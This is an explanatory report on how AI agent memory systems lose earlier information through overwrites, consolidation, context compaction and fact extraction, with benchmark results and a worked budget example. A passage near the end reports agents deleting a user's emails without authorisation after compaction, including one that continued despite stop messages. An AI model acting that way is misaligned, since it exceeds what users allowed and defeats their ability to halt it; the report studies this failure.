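# How AI memory systems lose earlier information when they overwrite and consolidate, and how to test for it

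## What an AI memory store does and when a loss is irreversible

An AI memory store is a body of text, records or linked facts that a software system keeps outside a language model and gives to the model when a task needs it. Its main users are agents, which are language models that work through many steps or sessions with tools and stored notes. A model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It answers from its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and from its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can read at once. The system therefore has to put anything an agent needs from an earlier conversation back into the context window.

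When new material arrives, some memory stores only add it to what they hold. Many others summarise, merge or replace what they already hold, so the agent may lose a detail it could recall a few days earlier.

### Why the context window is not enough

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without memory, it has to rediscover the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

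*Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the simplest remedy, keeping the whole history in the context window, fails. A history of many sessions outgrows any fixed window, even though windows now reach more than a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The computation needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length. Models also recall facts from the middle of a long text less reliably than facts near its beginning or end.

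Two conversation benchmarks recur in experiments on memory. LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024), consists of dialogues between two speakers over many sessions. The version used in *AMA* (2026) has ten dialogues, averaging about 16,600 tokens each, and 1,540 questions in total. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions, each placed after the last session of a chat history that contains the evidence and runs to about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that LoCoMo fits inside a modern context window, so a model may answer its questions without a memory store, whereas the larger LongMemEval setting does not fit. A long history can lower accuracy even when it fits. GPT-4o answered 87% of the LongMemEval questions correctly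 when given only the relevant sessions, but 61% when given the full 115,000 tokens. That model dates from 2024 and the gap may be smaller now, but long prompts still cost more to run.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of memory: notes stored outside the model, changes to the model's weights, and internal numerical states that the model carries along. This report is about losses from stored notes. These notes affect an agent only when the system retrieves them and puts them in the prompt.

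### One fact, four stages

Suppose that in March, a user planning a birthday dinner tells an assistant that she is allergic to nuts. In June, she asks it for a pasta recipe. The information about her allergy has to pass through four stages to affect the recipe.

The first is writing, in which the system stores the March conversation as a transcript, a summary, or a short fact that a model extracts, such as "User is allergic to nuts". The unaltered text of what she said is the original record. Some systems discard it after saving a summary or extracted facts.

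Maintenance starts at once and goes on through April and May, as the system reconciles old notes with new ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one common scheme, from the open-source store mem0. A model compares each new fact with the five most similar stored facts, then adds the new fact, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing. An update that replaces a stored item and keeps no copy of the old one is an overwrite. Consolidation means rewriting several items into fewer, shorter or more general ones. Both are useful because duplicates pile up, people move house and change jobs, and, as Du notes, recalling outdated information can be worse than recalling nothing.

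Retrieval happens in June, when the system searches the store and selects a few items to show the model. A request for pasta shares few words with a note about an allergy, so the note can be hard to find. The last step is use, when the model reads the selected notes with the request and writes a recipe.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, put the first two stages into one equation:

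M_t = Update(M_{t-1}, d_t)

Here d_t is the t-th piece of input, such as one conversation, and M_t is the memory state, the full contents of the store after the system has processed that input. If the March conversation is d_10 and the recipe request comes after d_40, the system retrieves from M_40, and the allergy record has gone through thirty more updates. Each of those updates starts from the previous state, not from the earlier conversations. So if M_12 no longer contains the allergy, later updates cannot restore it unless the user mentions it again or the system kept the March text somewhere.

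### Four failures that look alike

In June the assistant suggests a pesto with walnuts. The user sees one mistake, but four different histories could lie behind it.

| Failure | Allergy in the store in March? | In the store in June? | In the text the model read in June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stored | No | No | No |
| Stored and later destroyed | Yes | No | No |
| Still stored but not found | Yes | Yes | No |
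| Found but not used | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third column records retention: whether the needed information is still anywhere in the store.

All four occur in practice. In August 2024 Wu and colleagues tested the memory features of two commercial assistants by hand, using 97 questions and short histories of three to six sessions. Running on GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 58% of the questions correctly and Coze 33%. GPT-4o with the complete history in its context window answered 92%. Most of Coze's errors occurred because it had failed to record the information. ChatGPT generally recorded the evidence immediately but often altered it in later sessions as it compressed its notes. Both products have changed since, but the accuracy figures alone would not have shown a builder that they needed different repairs.

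Overwriting can also destroy information quickly. *AMBER* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, measured how long feedback from a website stayed in a memory that the agent overwrote as it worked. The feedback was in memory after one step in every run, but after two steps in only 25.6% of runs and after five in 0.8%. An agent that has lost an error message is liable to repeat the action that caused it.

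The third failure can occur even when the system has discarded nothing. In one LongMemEval experiment in the 1.5-million-token setting, the store held the original conversations, split into rounds. Recall of the relevant rounds was 0.58 when the search returned five results and 0.69 when it returned ten, though the rounds it missed were still in the store.

As for the fourth, GPT-4o scored 87% when given only the relevant sessions, so it got 13% of the questions wrong even though it had the evidence. Prompting it to extract notes from each session before answering cut the error rate to about 8%.

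An observer who sees only inputs and answers cannot tell these cases apart. Mao and colleagues call such failures "silent by construction" because the extracted facts are well formed, "update" is a legitimate choice, and the final answer reads fluently. In their example, a 0.6-billion-parameter model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family kept the fact about the car. The smaller model's output did not mark the update as an error, so the damage would show only when somebody asked about the car.

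### When a loss is irreversible

After either of the first two failures, the store no longer holds the fact, but it may still be recoverable. A loss is irreversible when nobody can reconstruct the information, except by a lucky guess, from anything the system still holds, including current notes, raw logs, earlier versions and backups.

One way to apply the definition is to ask whether anything that remains would be different if the fact had been different. Suppose consolidation has turned the March note into "User has a food allergy", and the system kept nothing else. If she had said shellfish instead of nuts, the system would now hold the same sentence. No reader, however capable, can tell from that sentence which of the two she said, and the recipe depends on that detail.

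In April the user mentions that she has taken up running, and a faulty update overwrites the allergy note with "User has taken up running". If the system stores only notes, the allergy information is permanently lost. The same overwrite is reversible in a system that keeps the original record and makes it accessible. For example, if the system has the March transcript and an index that leads back to it, an engineer can restore the note from the transcript, or the agent can search the transcript in June.

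Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, define reversibility as whether a system can re-derive dropped content if a later query needs it. They class archival and retrieval-backed schemes as reversible, and summarisation and eviction (deleting entries outright) as irreversible. Those labels apply to each method used alone. If a system keeps the full transcript as well as a summary, it can still recover what the summary dropped, and Du recommends this arrangement for any agent that runs for more than a handful of sessions. Zheng and colleagues call it "irreversible memory modification" when later updates remove what an earlier input contributed to the store. Under Colaco and Lahjouji's stricter definition, such a change is irreversible only if the text of that input is also gone from everywhere else.

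Surviving copies can help recover lost information, but the evidence about them comes from privacy research, which treats them as a problem. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, read the code of mem0 version 2.2.1 and found a second database that holds raw messages and the history of each memory. Deleting a memory also writes its old text to this database. In a separate experiment, they planted secrets in LoCoMo conversations, had a model write memories from them, issued requests to forget, and gave a simulated attacker every file and all current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets.

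The same experiment shows that a surviving copy makes a loss reversible only if someone can still decrypt it. The researchers also built a store, Linera, that encrypts each memory under a key that depends on the keys of the messages it came from. After a request to forget one message, nobody can compute the key for that message or for anything a model derived from it. The attacker then recovered none of the secrets, although the encrypted text could still be on the disk or in a backup.

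Whether information can be reached also depends on who is looking for it. A history table makes a deletion reversible for an engineer who opens the database, but it doesn't help the user in June if the agent searches only its current notes. Copies also expire. To protect people whose speech a wearable device picks up, Zheng and colleagues suggest retention rules such as rolling deletion of raw data within 24 hours. Under such a rule, a bad overwrite is reversible for a day at most if no other copy exists. There are good privacy reasons for these rules, but a builder who adopts them accepts that errors in the notes soon become permanent.

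### The plain retrieval baseline

One kind of store avoids destructive maintenance by doing no rewriting at all. The plain retrieval baseline cuts the original text into chunks, indexes them, and searches them when a question comes. Papers often call it naive RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation. Omri and colleagues describe two variants. One matches words. The other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Neither asks a language model to write or revise anything, and the store only grows:

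M_t = M_{t-1} ∪ {d_t}

The March message is therefore in M_40 word for word. As long as the system takes in all the input and deletes none of it, only the last two of the four failures can occur in the baseline, which makes it a natural control. If a store that rewrites its notes does worse than the baseline with the same model, the rewriting has not improved accuracy, even if it has shortened the prompt.

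Such results are common. Zheng and colleagues tested several stores on a simulated year of everyday conversation. With GPT-4o-mini answering open-ended questions, the baseline got 38.5% right. MemOS, which replaces the text with summaries, got 26.2%, and Mem0, which replaces it with short extracted facts, got 10.7%. A-Mem, which keeps the text and adds tags and links, scored within about a point of the baseline, and three points above it with a different model. The researchers asked each question as soon as the conversation contained its answer, so much of the damage probably happened when the stores first saved the information, before later updates had much chance to add to it. The gaps therefore don't cleanly measure overwriting. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) reports smaller differences on LoCoMo, where raw chunks matched or outperformed extracted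 facts and summaries, and the choice among the three changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points.

However, the baseline's accuracy fell more steeply than that of the other systems over the four quarters of the simulated year. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the growing amount of text that each search has to cover. Extraction can also help. Wu and colleagues found that replacing conversations with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall but raised it on questions that combine several sessions, perhaps because the facts present the same kind of information in a shorter, uniform format.

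## Why better search cannot recover what an update discarded

Better search can find the allergy note in June only if no update has erased it from the store.

The system has to write its notes before it knows what the user will ask, so updates discard information that later matters. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, call this the "write-before-query" barrier. If the system had known in March that the user would ask for a pasta recipe in June, it could have kept her nut allergy and dropped almost everything else she said.

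### Eight bits or one

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, use a small example to calculate how much more an agent must store when it doesn't know the question in advance. A history consists of eight independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. These could be eight yes/no facts about a user, where knowing one gives no hint about the others. Later someone asks about one of the eight, and the answer must always be right.

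If the system sees the question first and can reread the history, it needs to store only one bit, the answer, but if it has to write before seeing the question, it needs to store all eight bits of the history. Any two different histories differ in at least one bit, and someone may ask about that bit. If the system stored both histories identically, it would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them. Eight bits can form 256 histories, so the store needs 256 distinct states, more than the 128 that seven bits provide.

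The proof makes no assumption about the reader's ability, so a larger model or a better search engine doesn't change the result. The result does depend on which questions could be asked. Lin and colleagues also prove a general version. Each possible history determines a list of correct answers to every question that could be asked. If there are K different lists, the store needs log₂ K bits, rounded up, and that many are enough. For example, if nobody will ever ask about five of the eight facts, the store needs only three bits.

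Sometimes a later update, rather than a new question, makes a discarded detail matter. Suppose a project's deadline is Friday, and someone withdraws it so that the previous deadline applies again. A store that kept only "Friday" has no record of whether the previous deadline was Monday or Wednesday. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with 24 pairs of synthetic histories. The two histories in each pair led to the same answer at first but to different answers after the same update. Using a store that kept only the latest values, a DeepSeek model answered 96 of 96 questions correctly before the update and 32 of 96 after it. Using a store that also kept older valid values and records of cancellations, it answered all 96 correctly both times. A test that asked questions only before the update would have rated the two stores equal.

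The better store's success was partly luck. In eight of the histories, the update referred to a record that had looked irrelevant until then. The store kept the needed information in all eight, but in only 94 of 320 versions with renamed records, because its rule for choosing records depended on their names. When Zhang removed that dependence, the rule kept the needed information in only two of the original eight histories, since nothing had indicated in advance which record would matter.

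### Allowing some wrong answers

Few users expect a memory store to be right every time, so it is worth asking how much space a builder saves by accepting some errors. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, answered this for ordinary bits while studying whether quantum storage could do better. Suppose the history has n independent random bits, the store has m bits, and the reader must be able to answer a question about any one bit correctly with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then:

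m ≥ (1 − H(p)) n

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures the uncertainty left about a yes/no answer that is right with probability p. It is 0 when the answer is certain (p = 1) and 1 when it is a pure guess (p = 1/2).

Before reading the store, a reader has n bits of uncertainty about the history. If the reader can then determine each bit correctly with probability p, at most H(p) bits of uncertainty remain about each, or H(p)n in total. The store must therefore have supplied at least n − H(p)n bits of information, and a store of m bits can supply at most m.

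For 1,000 bits and 90% accuracy, H(0.9) is about 0.469, so the store needs at least 531 bits. At 99% accuracy it needs about 919. A simple way to reach 90% on average is to store 800 of the bits exactly and guess the other 200. Ambainis and colleagues show that some codes need far fewer, only slightly more than the bound, with an excess that grows like the logarithm of n. Nayak later proved in *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* that the same bound holds even for a store made of quantum bits.

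### Why real conversations compress better

The bound assumes that the bits are random and independent, that a question may ask about any of them, and that the reader has no information except what is in the store. Conversations usually meet none of these conditions. People repeat themselves, one fact often suggests another, and a language model already contains a lot of information about the world. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) derives a related limit for models with a fixed-size internal state, and notes that structured facts fall outside the theorem's premise without contradicting the theorem.

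Experiments on compressing a model's KV cache give some idea of how much redundancy there is. A KV cache holds the intermediate results that a model computes while reading a text, so that it can answer questions without rereading the text. *KVzip* (2025) reports that its method could delete up to 70% of this cache and still maintain accuracy on varied questions it had not seen when choosing what to delete.

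An agent can store even less when it knows what kind of question to expect. *Pre-Query Retention with Bounded Bit and Word Retrieval* (Singh and Singh, 2026) studied conversations in which a user describes what they want from a hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the agent later has to say whether a particular place fits. The agent could be asked about any of 222 places, but the yes/no answers could form only 5,904 different patterns, so 13 bits were enough to record which one applied. Those 13 bits reproduced every decision the agent would have made from its full list of the user's requirements, including wrong decisions caused by errors in that list. This works only if the catalogue is known in advance and a shared table of about 9 kilobytes is available for decoding. The 13 bits would be of little use for other kinds of question, such as what the user had said about their sister.

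Knowing the question before compressing can still help a lot. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, ran six KV-cache compression methods twice, once with the question visible during compression and once with it hidden. They compared each method with the best of three simple rules, such as keeping the beginning and the most recent part. On a scale from 0 to 1, the widely used method SnapKV averaged 0.132 above the best simple rule when the question was visible and 0.066 below it when the question was hidden. SnapKV scores importance using the last 64 tokens, which is where the question appears when it is visible. KeyDiff, whose formula doesn't use the question, improved by only 0.011 when the question was visible. A cache differs from a memory store, but in either case a compression method tested with the question visible may do much worse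 when it has to compress before the question is known.

Memory stores often lose facts when they still have plenty of space. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, calculated the minimum number of bits needed for a task about which services may access which resources, and it was far below every budget they tested. They also asked a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep a summary of the current permissions in at most 256 tokens and to rewrite it after every 16 events. After 256 events the summaries used only 171 tokens, yet they mentioned the service and resource in question in just 8 of 80 runs. The model had dropped items it classified as inactive, and later summaries never restored them. Most builders will therefore gain more from choosing better what to keep than from adding space. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proposes keeping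 the distinctions that affect later decisions, although this too requires guessing what those decisions will be.

### The retention ceiling

Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, measured how much improving retrieval can help when a store has already discarded facts. Each test episode was a stream of ten short facts followed by two questions. Three of the facts were distractors that were never asked about. Huang ran 300 episodes, with 600 questions in total, through every combination of five retention rules and five retrieval rules. One retention rule kept the newest facts and evicted the oldest, while another kept everything. The retrieval rules included random choice, word matching, embedding comparison, and a perfect retriever that always found the needed fact if the store held it. Each retrieval rule selected three facts, and recall was the share of questions for which the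 needed fact was among them.

Recall never exceeded retention in any combination, because the three selected facts always come from those in the store. The experiment shows how low this limit can be. With room for five facts and oldest-first eviction, the needed fact was still in the store for 46.8% of the questions, and word matching, embeddings and the perfect retriever all had a recall of exactly 46.8%. In all 319 failures with word matching, the store had already evicted the needed fact.

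Recall also fell sharply with memory age, the amount of input between a fact's first appearance and the question about it. It was 100% when at most two newer facts had arrived, 58.5% after three to five, and 0% after six to nine. A five-item store evicts a fact when the fifth newer one arrives, so the middle group includes both facts that were still stored and facts that had just been evicted. Huang also tried keeping distractors out of the store. This helped, but recall still fell to 31.2% for the oldest facts, and the method worked only because the distractors were labelled, which they would not be for a real agent.

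An earlier version of Huang's evaluation had suggested that better retrieval was worth far more than this. Four of the new results explain why:

| | Select the three newest facts | Select the three best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest five facts | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| Keep all ten facts | 31.3% | 100% |

The earlier evaluation in effect compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, a gain of 68.7 points. This overstated the benefit of matching the question, because the better method could also search facts that the other had deleted. When both methods searched the same five-fact store, matching the question added only 15.5 points. The remaining 53.2 points came from having all ten facts to search.

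Huang concludes that about three quarters of the apparent gain came from access to the full history, but that share depends on the order of the two changes. If a builder first keeps all ten facts but still selects the newest three, recall doesn't improve, and switching to the best matches then adds the whole 68.7 points. Lin and colleagues use another example to show that when two improvements work only in combination, the total gain doesn't determine how much credit each deserves. A firmer conclusion is that, as long as this five-fact store keeps the same facts, no retriever can beat selecting the newest ones by more than 15.5 points.

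Huang then repeated the experiment with real text from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each stream mixed the sentences of one paragraph with unrelated sentences, up to a total of ten. Retention again capped recall in all 25 combinations. Embeddings, which had only equalled word matching on the artificial facts, now did better. Their advantage fell from 6.0 points when the store kept everything to 1.7 points when it kept only the newest five sentences, so a better retriever helped less when the store had discarded more.

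These tests are very small. Each stream has only ten items, all from one sitting, and the store either keeps an item whole or deletes it. Nothing summarises or merges the items, so the 46.8% doesn't show how much a commercial memory product would lose. The ceiling applies more widely, but in a full memory system, where a model has reworded the facts, a separate diagnosis is needed to tell whether a fact survives. The ceiling limits how often the reader sees the evidence, not how often it answers correctly, because a reader can guess. On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test of how well an assistant adapts to a user, Lin and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model with no history chose the right option 45.7% of the time.

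### Reading the original record when the question comes

So far, the reader has had only the store's notes. If it can also open the original record, it can choose what to read once it knows the question. In the eight-bit example, a reader that can look up one bit of the original record needs no stored notes, as long as it knows where to look.

Notes can help a reader know where to look in an archive. Lin and colleagues describe an archive with four locations, each holding a random bit, where the answer is the bit at one particular location. A note of that location doesn't reveal whether the answer is 0 or 1, but it lets the reader find the answer in one read instead of an average of 2.5. If the reader is allowed only one read, the note cuts the error rate from 37.5% to zero. Measuring a note only by the answers it contains would therefore miss some of its value.

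Looking up a single fact is the easy case. Singh and Singh worked out what happens when the question can be any yes/no question about the whole record, such as whether it contains an even number of ones. The original record has n bits. The system writes notes in advance, and the reader sees all of them but may read at most R bits of the original. For exact answers, with R no more than half of n, the notes need about

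n − R − log₂ log₂ n

bits, give or take a few. Reading R bits thus saves R bits of notes and a tiny amount more. For a record of 1,024 bits, the researchers' method needs 1,021 bits of notes with one read and 1,006 with sixteen.

Real archives return blocks of text rather than single bits, and the small extra saving then usually disappears. If each read returns an eight-bit block, the best possible notes are a copy of every block the reader won't read. This holds for archives of up to 2²⁵⁵ blocks, which is more than anyone could build.

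These results are so discouraging because they cover every possible question, including many that depend on the entire record. Singh and Singh point out that the results don't show that natural-language questions are as hard. A question about the user's allergy needs only one or two passages, but one about how often she changed her mind during the year may need many, so a small number of reads is less likely to be enough for it.

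Notes that depend on an archive also become less useful if the archive disappears. Singh and Singh tested ten-bit records, allowing eight bits of notes per record and one read from the archive per question. Each question was whether two of the record's bits differed. Their specially coded notes were enough to answer every question with the archive but only 6.8% without it. Plain copies of eight of the ten bits were enough to answer 98.3% with the archive and 60.7% without it.

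Lin and colleagues tested the combination of notes and archive on ordinary conversation benchmarks. A DeepSeek model wrote up to 4,096 bytes of notes about each history without seeing the questions. For each question, a word-matching search could return up to 4,096 bytes of the original conversation. On the 500 questions of the smaller LongMemEval setting, which the DeepSeek model also answered, the notes alone scored 0.388 and the search results alone scored 0.410. Together they scored 0.598, compared with 0.668 for the complete history. Some of this gain may come from giving the model up to twice as much text, but the result suggests that each source often held something the other had missed.

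On that benchmark, the combination used about 115,700 input tokens per question, slightly more than the 113,700 for reading the complete history. The model had to read each whole history to write the notes, and each history had only one question. On LoCoMo, where each set of notes was used for about 200 questions, the combination used about 2,300 input tokens per question instead of 32,000, and it scored slightly higher than reading the complete history did.

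## Finding the operations that discard information

To find where a store loses facts, a builder can check what each operation reads, what it has the model write, what it then deletes, and whether the agent or an engineer can still reach an older copy. An operation's name is not a reliable guide, because an "update" can overwrite a record in one product and add a new dated record in another.

### A budget in four messages

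An invented history makes the operations easier to compare. A user is planning a team retreat with an assistant and sends four messages about money:

1. 2 March: "The budget for the retreat is $8,000."
2. 9 March: "That doesn't include travel, which head office pays for. Ask me before you book anything over $500."
3. 6 April: "Finance has cut the budget to $6,000, and it now has to cover travel."
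4. 20 April: "Finance has given way on travel, so go back to the old arrangement for that. The $6,000 stands."

Anyone who has all four messages can answer these five questions:

| Question | Answer | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| What is the budget now? | $6,000 | 4 |
| What was it originally? | $8,000 | 1 |
| Who pays for travel? | Head office | 2 and 4 |
| When did the budget have to cover travel? | From 6 to 20 April | 3 and 4 |
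| May the agent book a $700 coach without asking? | No | 2 |

Message 4 causes the most trouble because a reader who no longer has message 2 can't tell what "the old arrangement" refers to. The model outputs in the examples are also invented, but a competent model could plausibly write each of them.

### Context compaction

Compaction replaces the older part of a context window with a summary so that work can continue. Coding agents need it often, because each request to the model includes all the earlier messages, the files the agent has read and the results of its commands. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the agent sends only the compacted context to the model after compaction. If it worked from the full history, it would have to compact all of it again for every request.

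Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes compaction in Pi, a coding agent. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, Pi keeps roughly the latest 20,000 tokens unchanged, usually 5 to 20 turns. It converts everything earlier to plain text and sends it to a model in a separate request. The instructions for this request describe the model as a summarisation assistant instead of a coding assistant and specify a structured summary with sections for the goal, progress and key decisions. Pi then continues with its usual instructions, the summary and the recent turns.

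Pi appends the summary to the session as a new entry, so the older messages should still be in the session record, where a person can open them. However, the model no longer receives them.

Suppose the agent has spent the last week of April reading venue contracts, so all four budget messages fall before the cut point. The summary might contain these lines:

- Goal: book a team retreat.
- Progress: three venues shortlisted.
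- Key decisions: budget is $6,000, travel paid separately.

This summary is reasonable and is enough to answer the question about the current budget. But the context window alone no longer shows what the original budget was, who pays for travel, when the budget had to cover travel, or that the user wants to approve large bookings. The session record still has all four details.

An agent can use that record only if it knows that text is missing and where to find it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares what different coding agents put at the top of a compacted context. Pi opens with a note that a summary has replaced the earlier history. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a warning that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. With that location, an agent could look up who pays for travel. It is less likely to look up the approval rule, because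 the summary gives no sign that one existed.

The same study describes a summary as "a prediction about the session's future needs". Some compaction methods apply a fixed rule instead of predicting, such as keeping the user's messages and dropping old command output. That rule would have kept all four short budget messages, but also every other user message, whether or not it still mattered.

Text can also survive because the system reloads it from a file. According to Anthropic's documentation, after compaction Claude Code reloads most of what it loaded at startup, including the CLAUDE.md instruction file in the project's main folder. It also rereads up to five of the files the agent has used, choosing the most recently modified, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, and rules that apply only to certain files, load into the conversation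 when the agent opens a matching file, so compaction summarises them with everything else. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must persist into the main CLAUDE.md file.

### Instructions that disappear in compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described how an AI agent had deleted emails from her inbox without permission. She was using OpenClaw, a tool for running agents on one's own computer. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. In a post quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". She explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my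 original instruction".

This is Yue's own diagnosis, and it may be incomplete. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she may have missed one and hasn't worked that part out. Losing an earlier instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she sent it several messages telling it to stop.

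*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested a similar case. An agent cleaned up an inbox under a rule requiring approval before any deletion. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it, and the agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. The experiment used 20 random seeds and five versions of that message. No session had an unauthorised deletion before compaction, but 30% had one afterwards. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, the figure fell to 13%, with the same summary and mailbox. Missing text therefore accounts for a large part of the problem, but some agents deleted emails without approval even after the rule was repeated.

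Summaries seem especially likely to drop instructions about how to work or what not to do. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions between users and agents. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and a model acting as judge found about 81% of them in the next summary. The summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to do about six times more often than specifications of what to build.

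The difference matters more than the average because an agent can often recover a specification from its own work. If the agent has already made a spreadsheet for the retreat, the $6,000 figure is probably in it. The rule about bookings over $500 doesn't appear in anything the agent produces, so the agent can't recover it that way once the summary omits it.

Asking for constraints in the summarisation prompt doesn't reliably prevent this. The same study gave agents a programming benchmark and stated three rules against cheating once, at the start. The summarisation prompt asked for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist", but the first summary still dropped about one of the three rules on average. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per compaction and lost all three in 80% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 and never lost all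 three. A builder who changes the model that writes the summaries should therefore test the summaries again, even if the prompt stays the same.

### Rolling summaries

A rolling summary is a memory state consisting of a single text. When new material arrives, the model writes a complete new summary from the old one and the new material, and the system deletes the old one. Repeated compaction works the same way if the model writes each summary from the one before.

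| After message | The whole store |
|---|---|
| 1 | The retreat budget is $8,000. |
| 2 | The retreat budget is $8,000, excluding travel, which head office pays for. Ask before booking anything over $500. |
| 3 | Finance cut the retreat budget to $6,000, including travel. Ask before booking anything over $500. |
| 4 | The retreat budget is $6,000. Travel is back to the old arrangement. The user approves large bookings. |

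After message 3, the store no longer contains the original budget or who was paying for travel. Both details looked obsolete at the time, so dropping them was a reasonable way to keep the summary short. Two weeks later, message 4 brings back the travel arrangement, but the store can only record that there was one, so nobody reading it can tell who pays.

The $500 limit disappeared for a different reason. Message 4 has nothing to do with bookings, but the model had to rewrite the whole summary and shortened the sentence that contained the limit. Every rewrite can lose details from any part of the text, including parts unrelated to the new message, and these losses can build up over many rewrites.

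By the end, the store contains the answer only to the question about the current budget. The agent might still ask about the $700 coach if it happens to consider $700 a large booking. An older copy survives only if the system saves previous versions of the summary or keeps the messages elsewhere.

### Fact extraction

In fact extraction, a model reads new messages and writes a list of short, separate statements. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. The model receives a user message and the assistant's reply, along with the ten preceding messages and a summary of the conversation. It returns the facts from the new exchange that it judges worth remembering.

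Extraction deletes nothing that is already in the store. The loss happens on the way in, because any detail that the model leaves out never reaches the store at all, and it is gone for good if the system doesn't keep the messages. The budget history might produce these facts:

| After message | Facts added to the store |
|---|---|
| 1 | Retreat budget is $8,000. |
| 2 | Retreat budget excludes travel. User wants to approve bookings over $500. |
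| 3 | Finance cut retreat budget to $6,000. Retreat budget covers travel. |
| 4 | Retreat budget no longer covers travel. Retreat budget stays at $6,000. |

The model left out "which head office pays for" as an aside, so the store doesn't show who pays for travel. If the system doesn't date its facts, the store also can't be used to answer when the budget covered travel. An agent that retrieves only the undated fact "Retreat budget covers travel" can also be misled, because nothing indicates that it stopped being true.

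Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking How to Remember*, estimated how much extraction loses. For each test question, they took the correct answer, removed common words such as "the" and "of", and counted how many of the remaining words appeared anywhere in the original dialogue. They then did the same with the extracted facts:

coverage = (answer words found in the text) / (all answer words)

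For "Who pays for travel?" the answer words are "head" and "office". The four messages contain both words (100% coverage), while the extracted facts contain neither (0%).

Over all the questions, the facts lost 14.5% more information by this measure than the original dialogue did. It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative fall. If the dialogue covered 80% of the answer words, the facts would cover 65.5% if the figure means percentage points and 68.4% if it means a relative fall. For example, the extraction step left out the modifier "trans", which was needed for an accurate answer.

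The measure is easy to compute but crude. It counts a fact as lost if the extractor replaced "head office" with "headquarters", and as kept if the answer's words occur anywhere in the store, even in a note about something else. The 14.5% is therefore a rough indication of how much wording disappears, and the share of questions that become unanswerable could be higher or lower.

Extraction can be inconsistent as well as incomplete. In an example from Sun and colleagues, some speakers mention the Pomodoro technique by name, while others only describe working for 25 minutes and resting for five. If extraction doesn't link the two, they are stored differently, and a later search for "Pomodoro" may find only one of them.

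An extractor's instructions can exclude whole categories of information. Mem0's earlier extractor often left out statements by the assistant, such as a confirmation that it had booked a flight. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a new version that gives the assistant's statements the same weight as the user's. Mem0 reports that accuracy on LongMemEval questions about the assistant's statements rose from 46.4% to 98.2%, but the same release also changed other parts of the system.

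### Record updates

Many systems follow extraction with the add, update, delete or ignore step described earlier for Mem0. The table gives the original Mem0 rules for choosing among these operations, and what each one discards if the system keeps no history:

| Operation | When the model should choose it | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Add | No equivalent record exists | Nothing |
| Update | The new fact complements an existing record | Any detail of the old record that the new wording omits |
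| Delete | The new fact contradicts an existing record | The whole old record |
| Ignore | The store needs no change | The new fact |

With the budget history, the model could follow these rules correctly at every step:

| After message | Operations | The whole store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add A | A: Retreat budget is $8,000. |
| 2 | Update A, add B | A: Retreat budget is $8,000, excluding travel, which head office pays for. B: User wants to approve bookings over $500. |
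| 3 | Delete A, add C | B: User wants to approve bookings over $500. C: Retreat budget is $6,000 and covers travel. |
| 4 | Update C | B: User wants to approve bookings over $500. C: Retreat budget is $6,000. Travel follows the old arrangement. |

The original budget, the dates and the information about who pays for travel are gone. The approval rule survived word for word because no later message concerned record B, so the model never had to rewrite it. This is the main advantage of separate records over a rolling summary.

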